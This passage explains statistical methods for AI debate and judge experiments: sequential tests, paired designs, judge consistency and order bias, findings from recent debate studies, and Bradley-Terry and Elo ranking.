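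The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test in the 1940s that permits a look after every contest. His sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) compares two specific hypotheses, for example that the true win rate is 0.5 and that it is 0.6. It keeps a running likelihood ratio. Each win multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each loss multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The tester stops and accepts 0.6 when the ratio reaches an upper limit, or stops and accepts 0.5 when it falls to a lower one:

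upper limit = power / false-positive risk = 0.80/0.05 = 16

lower limit = (1 − power) / (1 − false-positive risk) = 0.20/0.95 = 0.21

Sixteen straight wins would reach the upper limit and seven straight losses the lower one.

The average length of the test is the average final value of the ratio's logarithm divided by the logarithm's average change per contest. If the true win rate is 0.6, each contest adds 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = 0.0201 on average. The logarithm ends at ln 16 = 2.77 in 80% of cases and at ln 0.21 = −1.56 in the other 20%, which averages 1.91. The test therefore takes about 1.91 / 0.0201 ≈ 95 contests on average, compared with 153 for a fixed design with the same risks. If the sides are equal, the average is about 66. These figures ignore the small overshoot at the end of each test, so real averages are slightly higher.

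The test's length is unpredictable, and a single run may go well past 153 contests. The test can also only accept one of its two hypotheses, even if both are wrong. If the true win rate is 0.55, halfway between them, the test lasts about 106 contests on average and accepts 0.6 about 36% of the time. A tester should therefore set the upper hypothesis at the smallest edge worth detecting.

Chess programmers routinely use the SPRT because most of their improvements are tiny. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Stockfish's two hypotheses are gains of 0 and 2 Elo points in a first round of fast games, and 0.5 and 2.5 in a second round of slower ones. On the ordinary Elo scale, a 2-point gain means a win rate of about 50.3%, which requires well over 200,000 contests under the fixed-size formula. In the worked example in Stockfish's *Creating my first test*,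 a developer removed some code and had to show that the program had not become appreciably weaker. The change passed after 38,008 fast games and 91,232 slow ones. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250824-1755* (2025) records another simplification that passed its fast round after only 16,352 games. The new version had a larger lead in those games, so the evidence accumulated sooner.

An SPRT is better at deciding between two hypotheses than at measuring how much better one side is. In *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Hammer describes a test of 0 against 5 Elo points that ended after 4,186 games with an estimated gain of 13.9 ± 7.6 points. He cautions that this estimate is not accurate and that the test establishes only which hypothesis is more likely. Stopping when results are unusually good tends to inflate the estimate, much as selecting significant studies does.

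Wald's test still requires the tester to name an alternative such as 0.6. Anytime-valid tests remove that requirement and stay valid whenever the tester chooses to look or stop. A simple one averages the likelihood ratio over every possible win rate from 0 to 1, with equal weight. After *w* wins in *n* contests, the average is

2^*n* / ((*n* + 1) × C(*n*, *w*))

where C(*n*, *w*) is the number of ways to choose *w* contests out of *n*. If the sides are equal, the probability that this number ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, for the same reason that a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets at fair odds has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding twenty.

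Eight straight wins give 256/9, or about 28, which is above the 20 needed to stop. Sixty wins out of 100 give only 0.9, which is no evidence of a difference. If one side keeps winning 60% of contests, the number reaches 20 after about 280 contests. A two-sided test with a fixed number of contests needs 194 for 80% power, so being free to stop at any moment can require more contests, though the increase is often acceptable.

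Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016) extend the idea to many contestants in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*. Their method recalculates a confidence interval around each contestant's win rate after every round. Once the intervals show that a contestant belongs in the top group or outside it, that contestant stops playing, and the remaining contests go to the undecided cases. They prove that the number of comparisons is close to the minimum possible, apart from logarithmic factors, but those factors and the constants can be large. For two contestants with a 60% to 40% split and a 5% risk of error, the published formula would require more than 4,000 rounds. The proof is therefore a useful guide to where contests should go, but its constants are a poor basis for deciding how many to run.

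### Using the same questions under both conditions

Pairing contests can reduce the number needed without increasing the risk of a wrong conclusion. In chess testing, two programs play each opening twice, swapping colours between games. If the opening strongly favours White, each program wins once and the pair doesn't change the difference in their scores. Without pairing, a program that happened to get White in those openings would look stronger than it was.

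Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes the saving from scoring games in pairs as substantial. In the worked example, the 91,232 slow games formed 45,616 pairs, and the two versions scored one point each in 61% of them. The variance of the pair totals was only about 36% of what it would have been for two unrelated games, so the paired games were as informative as roughly 250,000 unpaired ones. The saving depends on the openings and the programs, however. In Hammer's example, pairing reduced the variance by only about 3%.

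Debates allow the same design. Two debaters can argue a question twice, swapping sides the second time, before a new judge who hasn't seen the first debate. If the true answer is easy to defend, whoever defends it wins, so each debater wins once and the results cancel. Only questions that one debater wins from both sides are evidence that one debater is better.

Pairing also helps when comparing judge accuracy under two conditions, such as with and without a debate. Suppose accuracy is 70% without a debate and 75% with one. If each condition uses its own questions, detecting the difference with 80% power at the two-sided 5% level takes about 1,250 questions per condition, or 2,500 verdicts in total.

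If both conditions use the same questions, only the questions where the verdicts differ help show which condition is better. Suppose debate alone produces the right verdict on 10% of questions, and the other condition alone does on 5%. Debate then wins two-thirds of the questions where the verdicts differ, and the formula for a win rate of 2/3 shows that 69 such questions are needed. Because they make up 15% of all questions, finding 69 takes about 460 questions with two verdicts each, or 920 verdicts in total.

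Pairing saves fewer questions as the verdicts differ more often. If they differ on 25% of questions, split 15 to 10 in debate's favor, debate wins 60% of those questions, and the test needs 194 of them, or 776 questions in total. If the verdicts in the two conditions are independent, they will differ on 40% of questions and the total returns to 1,250. Pairing helps when some questions are hard for every judge and others are easy for every judge, because it removes that variation from the comparison. A tester can run a small pilot to measure the rate of disagreement before choosing a sample size.

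## How noisy are verdicts in actual AI debates?

The number of debates needed before a win counts as evidence depends on how often the true answer wins, which we can learn only from experiments. That rate moves towards one half when the outcome depends on something other than the truth, such as who judged the debate or which side spoke first. Experimenters can measure each source of variation by changing one part of a debate and keeping the rest the same.

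| Source of variation | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A new question | Debaters, judge and format |
| Arguments | The same debaters argue again from scratch | Question, sides and judge |
| Judge | Another judge reads the transcript | Transcript |
| Repetition | Nothing (the same judge reads the transcript again) | Everything |
| Speaking order | The side that comes first | Question, arguments and judge |

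In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used the bootstrap to estimate how much their results depended on the choice of questions. They repeatedly drew new sets of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result each time. With 976 programming problems, the 95% interval for debate's benefit to one AI judge was 7 points wide. With 120 grid puzzles, the intervals for two other judges were 17 and 20 points wide.

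Some questions also have wrong answer keys, so a judge can be marked wrong for a correct verdict. When Elasky and colleagues used AI models to review the 1,140 programming tasks in the benchmark BigCodeBench, they found at least one problem in 57% of them. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the automatic test required nine. Both debaters wrote ten-day solutions and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test, so the judge's verdict counted as a mistake.

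Researchers have measured the effect of the arguments less directly. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had a debater write four versions of each speech and submit the most persuasive one, and judges were about as accurate as when the debater wrote only one. Elasky and colleagues removed every speech after the critic's opening, and in the three pairings where debate helped, 94% to 99% of verdicts stayed the same. Neither experiment shows how often a verdict would change if the same debaters started again.

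### The same judge, asked again

An AI judge can read the same transcript many times without remembering its earlier verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of runs went against the judge's own majority verdict. These dissenting runs were concentrated in certain questions. About 30% of questions had none, while 28% had them in more than a fifth of runs.

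These figures are probably higher than usual because Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality. Yagubyan also shuffled their order between runs, so some reversals came from the change in order rather than from repetition.

Random reversals make a real difference between two sides harder to detect. Suppose a side would win a share *p* of contests if the judge always gave its usual verdict, and the judge reverses that verdict with probability *r*, whatever the question. The side then wins

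0.5 + (*p* − 0.5) × (1 − 2*r*)

With *r* = 13.6%, a 60% win rate shrinks to 57.3%, and detecting it with 80% power takes about 370 contests instead of 194. Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict removes much of this noise. In Yagubyan's data, 11 runs were enough for the majority to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time. The 50-run majority can still be wrong, since it shows the judge's usual verdict and not necessarily the correct one.

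Newer and larger models are more consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with reference verdicts, 98.6% of Claude Opus 4.6's runs matched its majority verdict. By the formula above, a 1.4% reversal rate would raise the number of contests needed by only about 6%.

Consistency also depends on the set-up. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that the model Qwen 3 gave the same judgement on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench, another benchmark for AI judges. *Reliability without Validity* finds that on the same benchmark, 99.5% of runs by Qwen 3 8B, a small version of the model, matched its majority verdict. The gap is too large to be luck and probably comes from differences in settings, scoring or model version.

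The wording of the request also matters. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared how often 25 AI judges agreed with themselves when the request was identical and when only its wording changed. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. An experimenter should therefore measure consistency with the exact judge, settings and prompt that the debates will use.

### Speaking order

Rerunning a judge does not reveal whether it favours whatever it reads first. *Reliability without Validity* measured both kinds of inconsistency on JudgeBench:

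| Judge | Runs that match the judge's majority verdict | Verdicts that reverse when the order is swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.6% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5% | 18.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 98.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.9% | 38.0% |

Qwen 3 8B was as repeatable as the best judges but reversed more than a third of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. If exactly one answer is right, every reversal means one of the two verdicts is wrong. A judge that reverses a share *f* of its verdicts can therefore be right at most 1 − *f*/2 of the time, averaged over both orders. For GPT-4o-mini, that limit is 81%.

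Those judges compared finished answers. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to debate, because its AI judges decided legal disputes argued by two AI advocates. Swapping the order of the two sides changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no statistically significant preference for either position (it chose the first party 43.5% of the time), but the swap still changed 18% of its verdicts, which a check for overall preference alone would have missed.

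If a judge's verdict reverses when it sees the two answers in the opposite order, the verdict is not evidence for either side. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four AI judges compared pairs of answers in both orders. When the swap changed the verdict, the original verdict had been right 47% to 51% of the time, no better than chance. When the verdict stayed the same, it was still right only 60% to 69% of the time.

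Carro and colleagues measured the effect in debates by showing AI judges the same arguments in both orders. The small open model Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. A win for the second debater is then stronger evidence than a win for the first:

likelihood ratio if the first debater wins = 0.833 / (1 − 0.424) = 1.4

likelihood ratio if the second debater wins = 0.424 / (1 − 0.833) = 2.5

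Using the judge's average accuracy of 63% would give a ratio of 1.7 in both cases. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect in the same study. The direction of the bias can also change with the format. In 2025 the same group had found that judges favoured the second speaker when that speaker could answer the first within each round.

Experimenters have to vary the speaking order within each question to separate its effect from the question's difficulty. Liu and colleagues kept the order fixed within each of their four detective stories, with the true side first in two stories and second in the other two. If people judged more accurately when the true side spoke first, the reason might be that those two stories were easier.

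Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, recommended judging every question in both orders. Kenton and colleagues found that this made no significant difference to average accuracy, and concluded that randomising the order is enough. They are right if the aim is to estimate average accuracy, but someone who has to rely on one verdict should still have the question judged in both orders to check whether the verdict depends on position.

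Always putting the correct answer first can badly distort the results. According to the 2024 paper by Kenton and colleagues, Khan's team did this whenever they showed the answers in only one order. A judge like Llama 3.1 8B would have scored 83% in such a test instead of 63%.

### Different judges

Even people who regularly review debates disagree with one another. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) reports that human reviewers of competitive debates agreed 73% to 74% of the time, counting ties as agreement. Competitive debates have no answer key, so the agreement rate doesn't directly measure accuracy. But if one side had been right in each debate, the reviewers' average accuracy could have been at most 87%, because one reviewer would have been wrong whenever two disagreed.

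AI judges disagree about as often. The two models that Yagubyan tested reached the same majority verdict on 76% of questions. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a jury of AI models was unanimous in only 23 of 60 debates on policy questions. The jury also sided against the proposal in 72% of debates, although the researchers had tried to balance the topics. They could not explain this preference and left the jury's verdicts out of their main findings.

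Khan and colleagues found that accuracy varied more among their 21 human judges in consultancy than in debate, mainly because some judges were much better than others at resisting a consultant who argued for the wrong answer. The researchers had selected these judges for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well, so a less carefully selected group would probably vary more.

### What earlier experiments found

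The first encouraging results came from reading-comprehension tests in which the debaters could read a story and the judge could not. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that in experiments by Khan and colleagues, judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as consultants got better at winning, but the AI judge was far too trusting, believing the consultant about 90% of the time. A later study with a better-calibrated judge also found that accuracy rose with the debaters' strength.

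In these tests, debate may have helped simply by giving the judge quotations from the hidden story. Kenton and colleagues checked this in 2024 with nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions that judge and debaters could see equally well. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. But debate clearly improved on the judge answering alone only when there was a hidden text, and even then not for the weakest judge. On the other tasks, debate helped little or not at all, and it made the judge less accurate when the judge was the same model as the debaters.

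The same study found no significant difference when debates were shortened from three rounds to one, or when debaters spoke in turn instead of simultaneously. It could still have missed moderate effects. The five text-only tasks without a hidden text had 128 questions each, or 640 in total. If judges are right about 75% of the time, comparing two unpaired sets of 640 verdicts can reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more. Pairing the verdicts by question would make the comparison more sensitive.

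Two studies from 2026 changed this picture by finding benefits without a hidden text, but only for some judges.

### People improved after a debate, but how accurate were they?

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair for three rounds. The researchers collected 507 human decisions in five experiments on debate, consultancy and group discussion.

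In the main debate experiment, each person chose a statement before and after reading one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = .028 after correction for multiple tests). In the consultancy experiment, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

Of the 92 people in the debate experiment, 19 switched from the false statement to the true one and only 4 switched the other way. That is good evidence that the debates moved people towards the truth, because each person serves as their own comparison.

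The evidence about their final accuracy is much weaker. After the debate, 53 of the 92 (57.6%) were right, with a 95% interval of 47% to 67%, which includes 50%. If the true accuracy was 57.6%, a test with 92 people had only about a 30% chance of showing that it was above 50%.

The group-discussion experiments provide more data, because participants gave an individual verdict after reading the debate and before talking to anyone. Adding those verdicts gives 190 right out of 324, or 58.6%, with an interval from 53% to 64%, so these judges did slightly better than a coin toss.

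Debate's advantage over consultancy is also uncertain. Final accuracy was about 9 points higher with debate, with an interval from −6 to +24. The changes in accuracy favour debate more clearly, but the debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve.

Judges' accuracy depended heavily on what they knew beforehand. Before the debate, the researchers asked them about the general topic, for example whether supersonic aircraft exist. Judges who answered correctly were 70% accurate after the debate, compared with 44% for those who answered incorrectly. The researchers kept the two groups about equal in size, so the overall accuracy of 57.6% partly reflects that choice. A better-informed group would probably have scored higher.

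Results for AI judges were mixed. After the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant (*p* = .068). Three other commercial models changed by 3 points or less. The small open model Gemma 3 4B fell the most, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Most of these models already knew most of the answers, so their high accuracy after debate doesn't show that debate works well. Of its 198 verdicts, GPT-5.2 corrected 13 after debate and made two new mistakes. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. This fits the earlier experiments with hidden texts, but the study did not test it directly.

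### When a critic helps an AI judge

Elasky and colleagues gave the judges both the problem and the proposed answer, so nothing was hidden from them. They paired five debater models with weaker judges and compared proposer-critic debate with consultancy. Their consultant defended an answer it had produced itself, unlike most consultants in earlier studies.

The judges were scored by macro-F1, which is harder to inflate than accuracy. An F1 score combines the share of approved answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge approves. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for rejecting wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. The table gives the gain from debate in macro-F1 points, on a scale of 0 to 100.

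| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

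With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was 7.3 points, so the gains in the three successful pairings ranged from 7 to 16 points.

For the other two pairs, the researchers calculate minimum detectable effects of 3.3 points (gpt-oss) and 4.6 points (the smaller Qwen pair). They conclude only that debate did not help by more than about 3 to 5 points, not that it had no effect. The intervals in the table support this conclusion.

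They propose that debate helps only when the critic gives the judge a "usable advantage". This requires the critic to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and the judge to check the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was not meaningfully better than the judge, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. For gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done its own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

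This explanation is plausible, but with only five pairings, a measure unrelated to debate would still rank the three successful pairings above the other two by chance one time in ten. The researchers considered another measure, how much better each model is at checking answers than at producing them, but it did not separate the two groups. The two parts of their condition also failed together, so the data cannot show whether both are necessary. They acknowledge that the condition is a hypothesis and that differences in general ability could explain some of the pattern.

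The judge's prompt and size had a large effect on the apparent benefit. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through its own check. Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions and had judges of two sizes read the same transcripts by the larger Qwen model:

| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy score | Debate score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
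| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

The debate score hardly changed, but the judge's score without a critic rose, so the gain from debate fell from 14 points to about 2, which is not statistically significant. A large benefit from debate can therefore mean that the comparison used a poor prompt or a weak judge.

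However, a simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's debate score from 78.7 to 73.2, partly because more of its verdicts were in a format the software could not read.

### What accuracy to plan for

For questions that judges cannot reliably answer alone, these experiments support planning for judge accuracy between about 55% and 85%. People judging unfamiliar scientific claims scored near the bottom of that range, and people judging skilled human debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues scored 84%. Some AI judges fell outside the range. Gemma 3 4B scored below 50%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 96% on the statements used by Carro and colleagues, but it had scored 93% before reading any debate.

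A two-sided test with 80% power needs 783 debates to show that verdicts favour the true answer more often than chance if the judge is right 55% of the time, 194 at 60%, 47 at 70% and 20 at 80%. Experimenters can estimate the judge's accuracy by running a pilot on questions with known answers, but a small pilot gives an imprecise estimate. If the judge is right in 35 of 50 pilot debates, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 56% to 81%, and the number of debates needed could be between 18 and 543. It is safer to plan for the lowest accuracy in the interval, or to use a sequential test that can stop early if the judge turns out to be more accurate.

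## How does the Bradley-Terry model rank contestants whose performances overlap?

A weaker contestant sometimes beats a stronger one, so nobody can rank contestants just by looking at who beat whom. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to handle this. He was studying how people compare things such as weights, handwriting samples and statements about capital punishment, but his idea fits contests equally well. Each contestant's performance varies around an average from one contest to the next, and whoever performs better in a given contest wins it. If two contestants' ranges of performance overlap, the one with the lower average sometimes wins, so a single win shows only who did better on that occasion.

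### From performances to win rates

Suppose that A's performances average 200 points more than B's, and that each contestant's performances follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 200 points. The difference between their performances then averages 200 points, with a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or 283. B wins whenever that difference falls below zero, which happens 24% of the time. Thurstone's model in its simplest form is

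P(A beats B) = Φ((A's average − B's average) / (√2 × standard deviation))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *x*. Doubling both the gap and the standard deviation leaves the win rate unchanged. Results therefore measure the gap between two contestants only relative to how much their performances vary, and cannot separate a small gap from erratic performances.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a slightly different model in 1952. It follows from the same picture if performances follow a Gumbel curve, which has a longer tail of unusually good performances than of unusually bad ones. This curve roughly describes the best of many independent attempts, so it might suit a debater that drafts many arguments and uses the strongest. *Ludometrics* (2018), a paper on measuring luck in games, calls this reading of the Bradley-Terry model a "latent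 performance model".

With a Gumbel curve, a contestant of strength *s* performs below level *x* with probability exp(−e^(*s* − *x*)). To find how often A (strength *a*) beats B (strength *b*), multiply the probability density of each possible performance by A by the probability that B falls below it, and add up over all levels:

P(A beats B) = ∫ e^(*a* − *x*) exp(−e^(*a* − *x*)) exp(−e^(*b* − *x*)) d*x* = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

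Dividing top and bottom by e^*a* gives 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)), the S-shaped logistic curve. The odds that A beats B are e^(*a* − *b*), so the logarithm of the odds is simply the difference in strength. Many papers write π for e^*s*, which gives the model its most familiar form:

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already described the model in 1928 for rating chess players, and that it usually gives very similar results to Thurstone's model in practice. In the example above, both give A a 76% chance of winning if the logistic curve uses the scale described below. The models differ mainly in extreme mismatches. With a gap of 800 points, the weaker side wins about one contest in 430 under Thurstone's normal curve and one in 101 under the Bradley-Terry logistic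 curve. Hardly any set of debates would be large enough to show which curve is right.

### The Elo scale

The Elo scale expresses the same differences in chess units, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one. If A beats B with probability *p*, then

gap in Elo points = 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*))

| Win rate of the stronger side | Gap in Elo points (rounded) |
|---|---|
| 51% | 7 |
| 55% | 35 |
| 60% | 70 |
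| 64% | 100 |
| 76% | 200 |
| 91% | 400 |

A debater that gains 100 Elo points from training should therefore beat its earlier version 64% of the time and lose the other 36%. Software often reports strengths as natural logarithms, and one unit on that scale equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points.

Only the differences between ratings have meaning, because adding 500 points to everyone changes no win probability, so somebody has to choose the zero point. *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models convert documents into web pages, sets the average of its models to zero, so a negative score means only that a model is below that average. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two AI models gave the better answer, fixed one older model at 1,114 points and measured the rest against it (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can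 Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*). A rating of 1,300 there can't be compared with a rating of 1,300 among debaters.

### Two kinds of overlap

Two contestants' performances overlap when the weaker one sometimes performs better. The uncertainty intervals around their estimated strengths can also overlap, meaning that the intervals share some values. More contests reduce only the interval overlap, because performance overlap is a property of the contestants rather than the evidence.

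Suppose A wins 60 of 100 contests against B. The 95% interval for the rating gap runs from about 3 to 144 Elo points. If A wins 6,000 of 10,000, the interval is ten times narrower, from about 63 to 77 points, and leaves no reasonable doubt that A is stronger. But B still won 4,000 contests and will probably win about 40% of the next 10,000.

A reader who confuses A's chance of winning one debate with the certainty that A ranks above B may see B win often and wrongly conclude that the ranking is uncertain. The same confusion may lead a reader who sees a narrow interval to trust A to win the next debate, although the chance of that is still only 60%.

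### Fitting strengths to results

The strengths are usually estimated by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed results most probable. Suppose A beats B in 12 of 20 debates, and B beats C in 12 of 20, but A and C never meet. The odds are 3 to 2 in each pair. Under the model, strength differences add up, so odds multiply, and A should beat C with odds of 9 to 4, or 69% of the time. On the Elo scale, A is about 70.4 points above B, B is the same distance above C, and A is about 141 points above C.

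Hamilton and colleagues relay the mathematician Thomas Jech's argument for why this is sensible. In his argument, A plays B once and B plays C once. If A beats B and B beats C, that counts as a win for A over C. If B beats A and C beats B, it counts as a win for C over A. Jech ignores the other cases. In the example, A gets the win with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and C with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which again gives odds of 9 to 4. Jech considered this the only correct way to compare teams that had not all met, which Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". They are right to be cautious, since A might have a particular weakness against C that no debate with B would reveal.

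Now suppose that A and C meet, and each wins five of ten debates. The direct results suggest that they are equal, whereas the indirect ones suggest a gap of 141 points. The model has to fit one set of strengths to all 50 debates. At the best fit, each contestant's total expected wins must equal the number it actually won (Butler and Whelan, 2000, *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*). Here A won 17, B won 20 and C won 13.

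They also describe a simple procedure for finding the solution. Start with π = 1 for everyone, then repeatedly replace each contestant's strength using

new π_i = wins of *i* / (sum of 1/(π_i + π_j) over all of *i*'s contests)

A's 30 debates each contribute 1/2, so its first new value is its 17 wins divided by 15, or 1.13. B's is 20/20, or 1, and C's is 13/15, or 0.87. The second round gives 1.18, 1.00 and 0.83. With B's value scaled to 1, the values eventually settle at 1.22, 1 and 0.82. In Elo points, A is 35 above B and 70 above C. At these ratings, A should win about 55% of its 20 debates against B and 60% of its 10 against C, for a total of 17, which matches its actual wins.

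The estimated gap between A and C is 70 points, halfway between the direct and indirect estimates, because the ten direct debates are about as informative as the forty indirect ones. When contestants are nearly equal, comparing two of them through a third generally takes four times as many contests as comparing them directly, because each half of the comparison gets only half of the contests and the errors of both halves add up. A developer who mainly wants to know whether A is better than C would therefore learn more per debate by having them debate each other.

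The estimates depend only on the schedule and each contestant's total wins. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, reversing all three results does not change any estimate. The model treats such cycles as luck, which is a mistake if one style of arguing reliably beats another.

The model can also allow for the advantage of going first. Butler and Whelan describe a version, designed for taste tests and home games, that adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of whichever side has the favoured position. In this version, arguing for the truth was worth about 113 Elo points and speaking first about 166 when the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, an AI model that strongly favoured the first speaker.

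Chess ratings change after every game instead of coming from one fit to all the results. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, point out that such running scores do not converge to the true strengths. A fit to all the results does, if true strengths exist. If one contest can move a rating by up to 32 points, and a contestant always plays near-equals whose ratings are correct, its rating will keep fluctuating around the true value with a standard deviation of about 53 points, however many contests it plays. Running scores are useful when strengths change over time, but poor for comparing fixed versions of a model. Angelopoulos and colleagues use them in RedTeam Arena, which ranks AI models, target phrases and human players together, so small gaps in that ranking are unreliable.

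### Unbeaten contestants

If A wins all ten of its debates against B, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the rating gap between them is infinite, because the probability of ten straight wins, *p*^10, keeps rising as A's win rate *p* approaches 100%. But ten wins are not enough reason to believe that B could never win. They put a lower bound of 74% on A's win rate, which corresponds to a gap of only 183 Elo points, and they put no upper bound on the gap.

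The usual solution is to add a prior, a starting assumption about which strengths are plausible. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (Grishina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which strengths follow a normal curve centered on zero, and the data help determine the curve's width. This prior makes large strengths improbable, so the estimate stops rising when a further increase would reduce plausibility more than it would improve the fit to the data.

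The estimated rating gap between an unbeaten contestant and its opponent depends heavily on the prior. If the prior gives each contestant's strength a standard deviation of 1 on the natural-log scale (174 Elo points), the most probable gap after ten straight wins is 370 points. If the standard deviation is 2, the gap is 553 points. Once both sides have won a fair number of contests, the choice of prior hardly matters. For a record of 60 wins and 40 losses, the estimate is 70 points without a prior and 69 with the first one.

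*AmbiHTMLBench* uses a far weaker prior, a small penalty on extreme strengths that is meant only to stabilise the calculation. That is reasonable for models that each appear in 2,000 comparisons. For ten straight wins, the same penalty would give a finite but implausibly large gap of about 1,360 points, or odds of more than 2,500 to 1. Refitting the model with several priors is a sensible way to check whether the choice affects the ranking. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) did this when using the Bradley-Terry model to compare ways of measuring an AI model's uncertainty, and found that the order of the methods stayed the same.

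### Groups that never meet

The model can compare two contestants only if a chain of contests connects them. Suppose two laboratories each run a league among their own debaters, and the best debater in each has a rating of 1,600. If no debater from one league has met any from the other, these ratings are not comparable, because the model would fit the data equally well if everyone in one league were rated 300 points higher.

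One contest between the leagues is not enough, because the league that won it is unbeaten against the other, which makes the estimated gap between them infinite. Butler and Whelan give the exact requirement, which the mathematician Lester Ford proved in 1957. However the contestants are divided into two groups, each group must have won at least one contest against the other. Otherwise, the estimated chance of a win is 0%, 100% or undetermined for some pairs, and Butler and Whelan provide a method for finding those pairs.

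Meeting Ford's condition makes the estimates finite but not precise. If a debater from one league meets a debater from the other twice and each wins once, the estimated gap between them is zero, but the uncertainty is hundreds of points. Organisers who want one ranking therefore need many contests between groups. If they choose pairings at random, each contestant in a large league of *n* needs, on average, somewhat more than ln(*n*) opponents for the league to be connected, or about five in a league of 100.

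### Ties

The basic model doesn't allow ties, so its users handle them in one of three ways. The simplest is to count a tie as half a win for each side, as Grishina and colleagues do. Another is to leave ties out, as *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) does when ranking AI models by visual creativity. A third is to use Roger Davidson's 1970 model, which treats a tie as a separate outcome that is most likely between equally strong contestants.

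The treatment of ties can change the estimated gap considerably. Suppose that in 100 debates A wins 30, B wins 20, and 50 are ties. Counting ties as half-wins gives A 55% and a gap of 35 Elo points. Leaving them out gives A 60% of the decided debates and a gap of 70. Davidson's model predicts ties as well, but it also gives a gap of 70 because its strengths describe the odds of winning when there is no tie. Half-wins are fine for ranking contestants, but the sizes of gaps in two studies are comparable only if both studies treated ties the same way.

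In the version of Chatbot Arena's method that Huang and colleagues analyse, each win counts as two wins and each tie counts as one win and one loss. This gives the same strengths as counting each win once and each tie as half a win for each side, because doubling all the results doesn't change the best fit. But a standard error calculated as if every counted result were a separate contest would be too small by a factor of √2.

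### How precise a rating is

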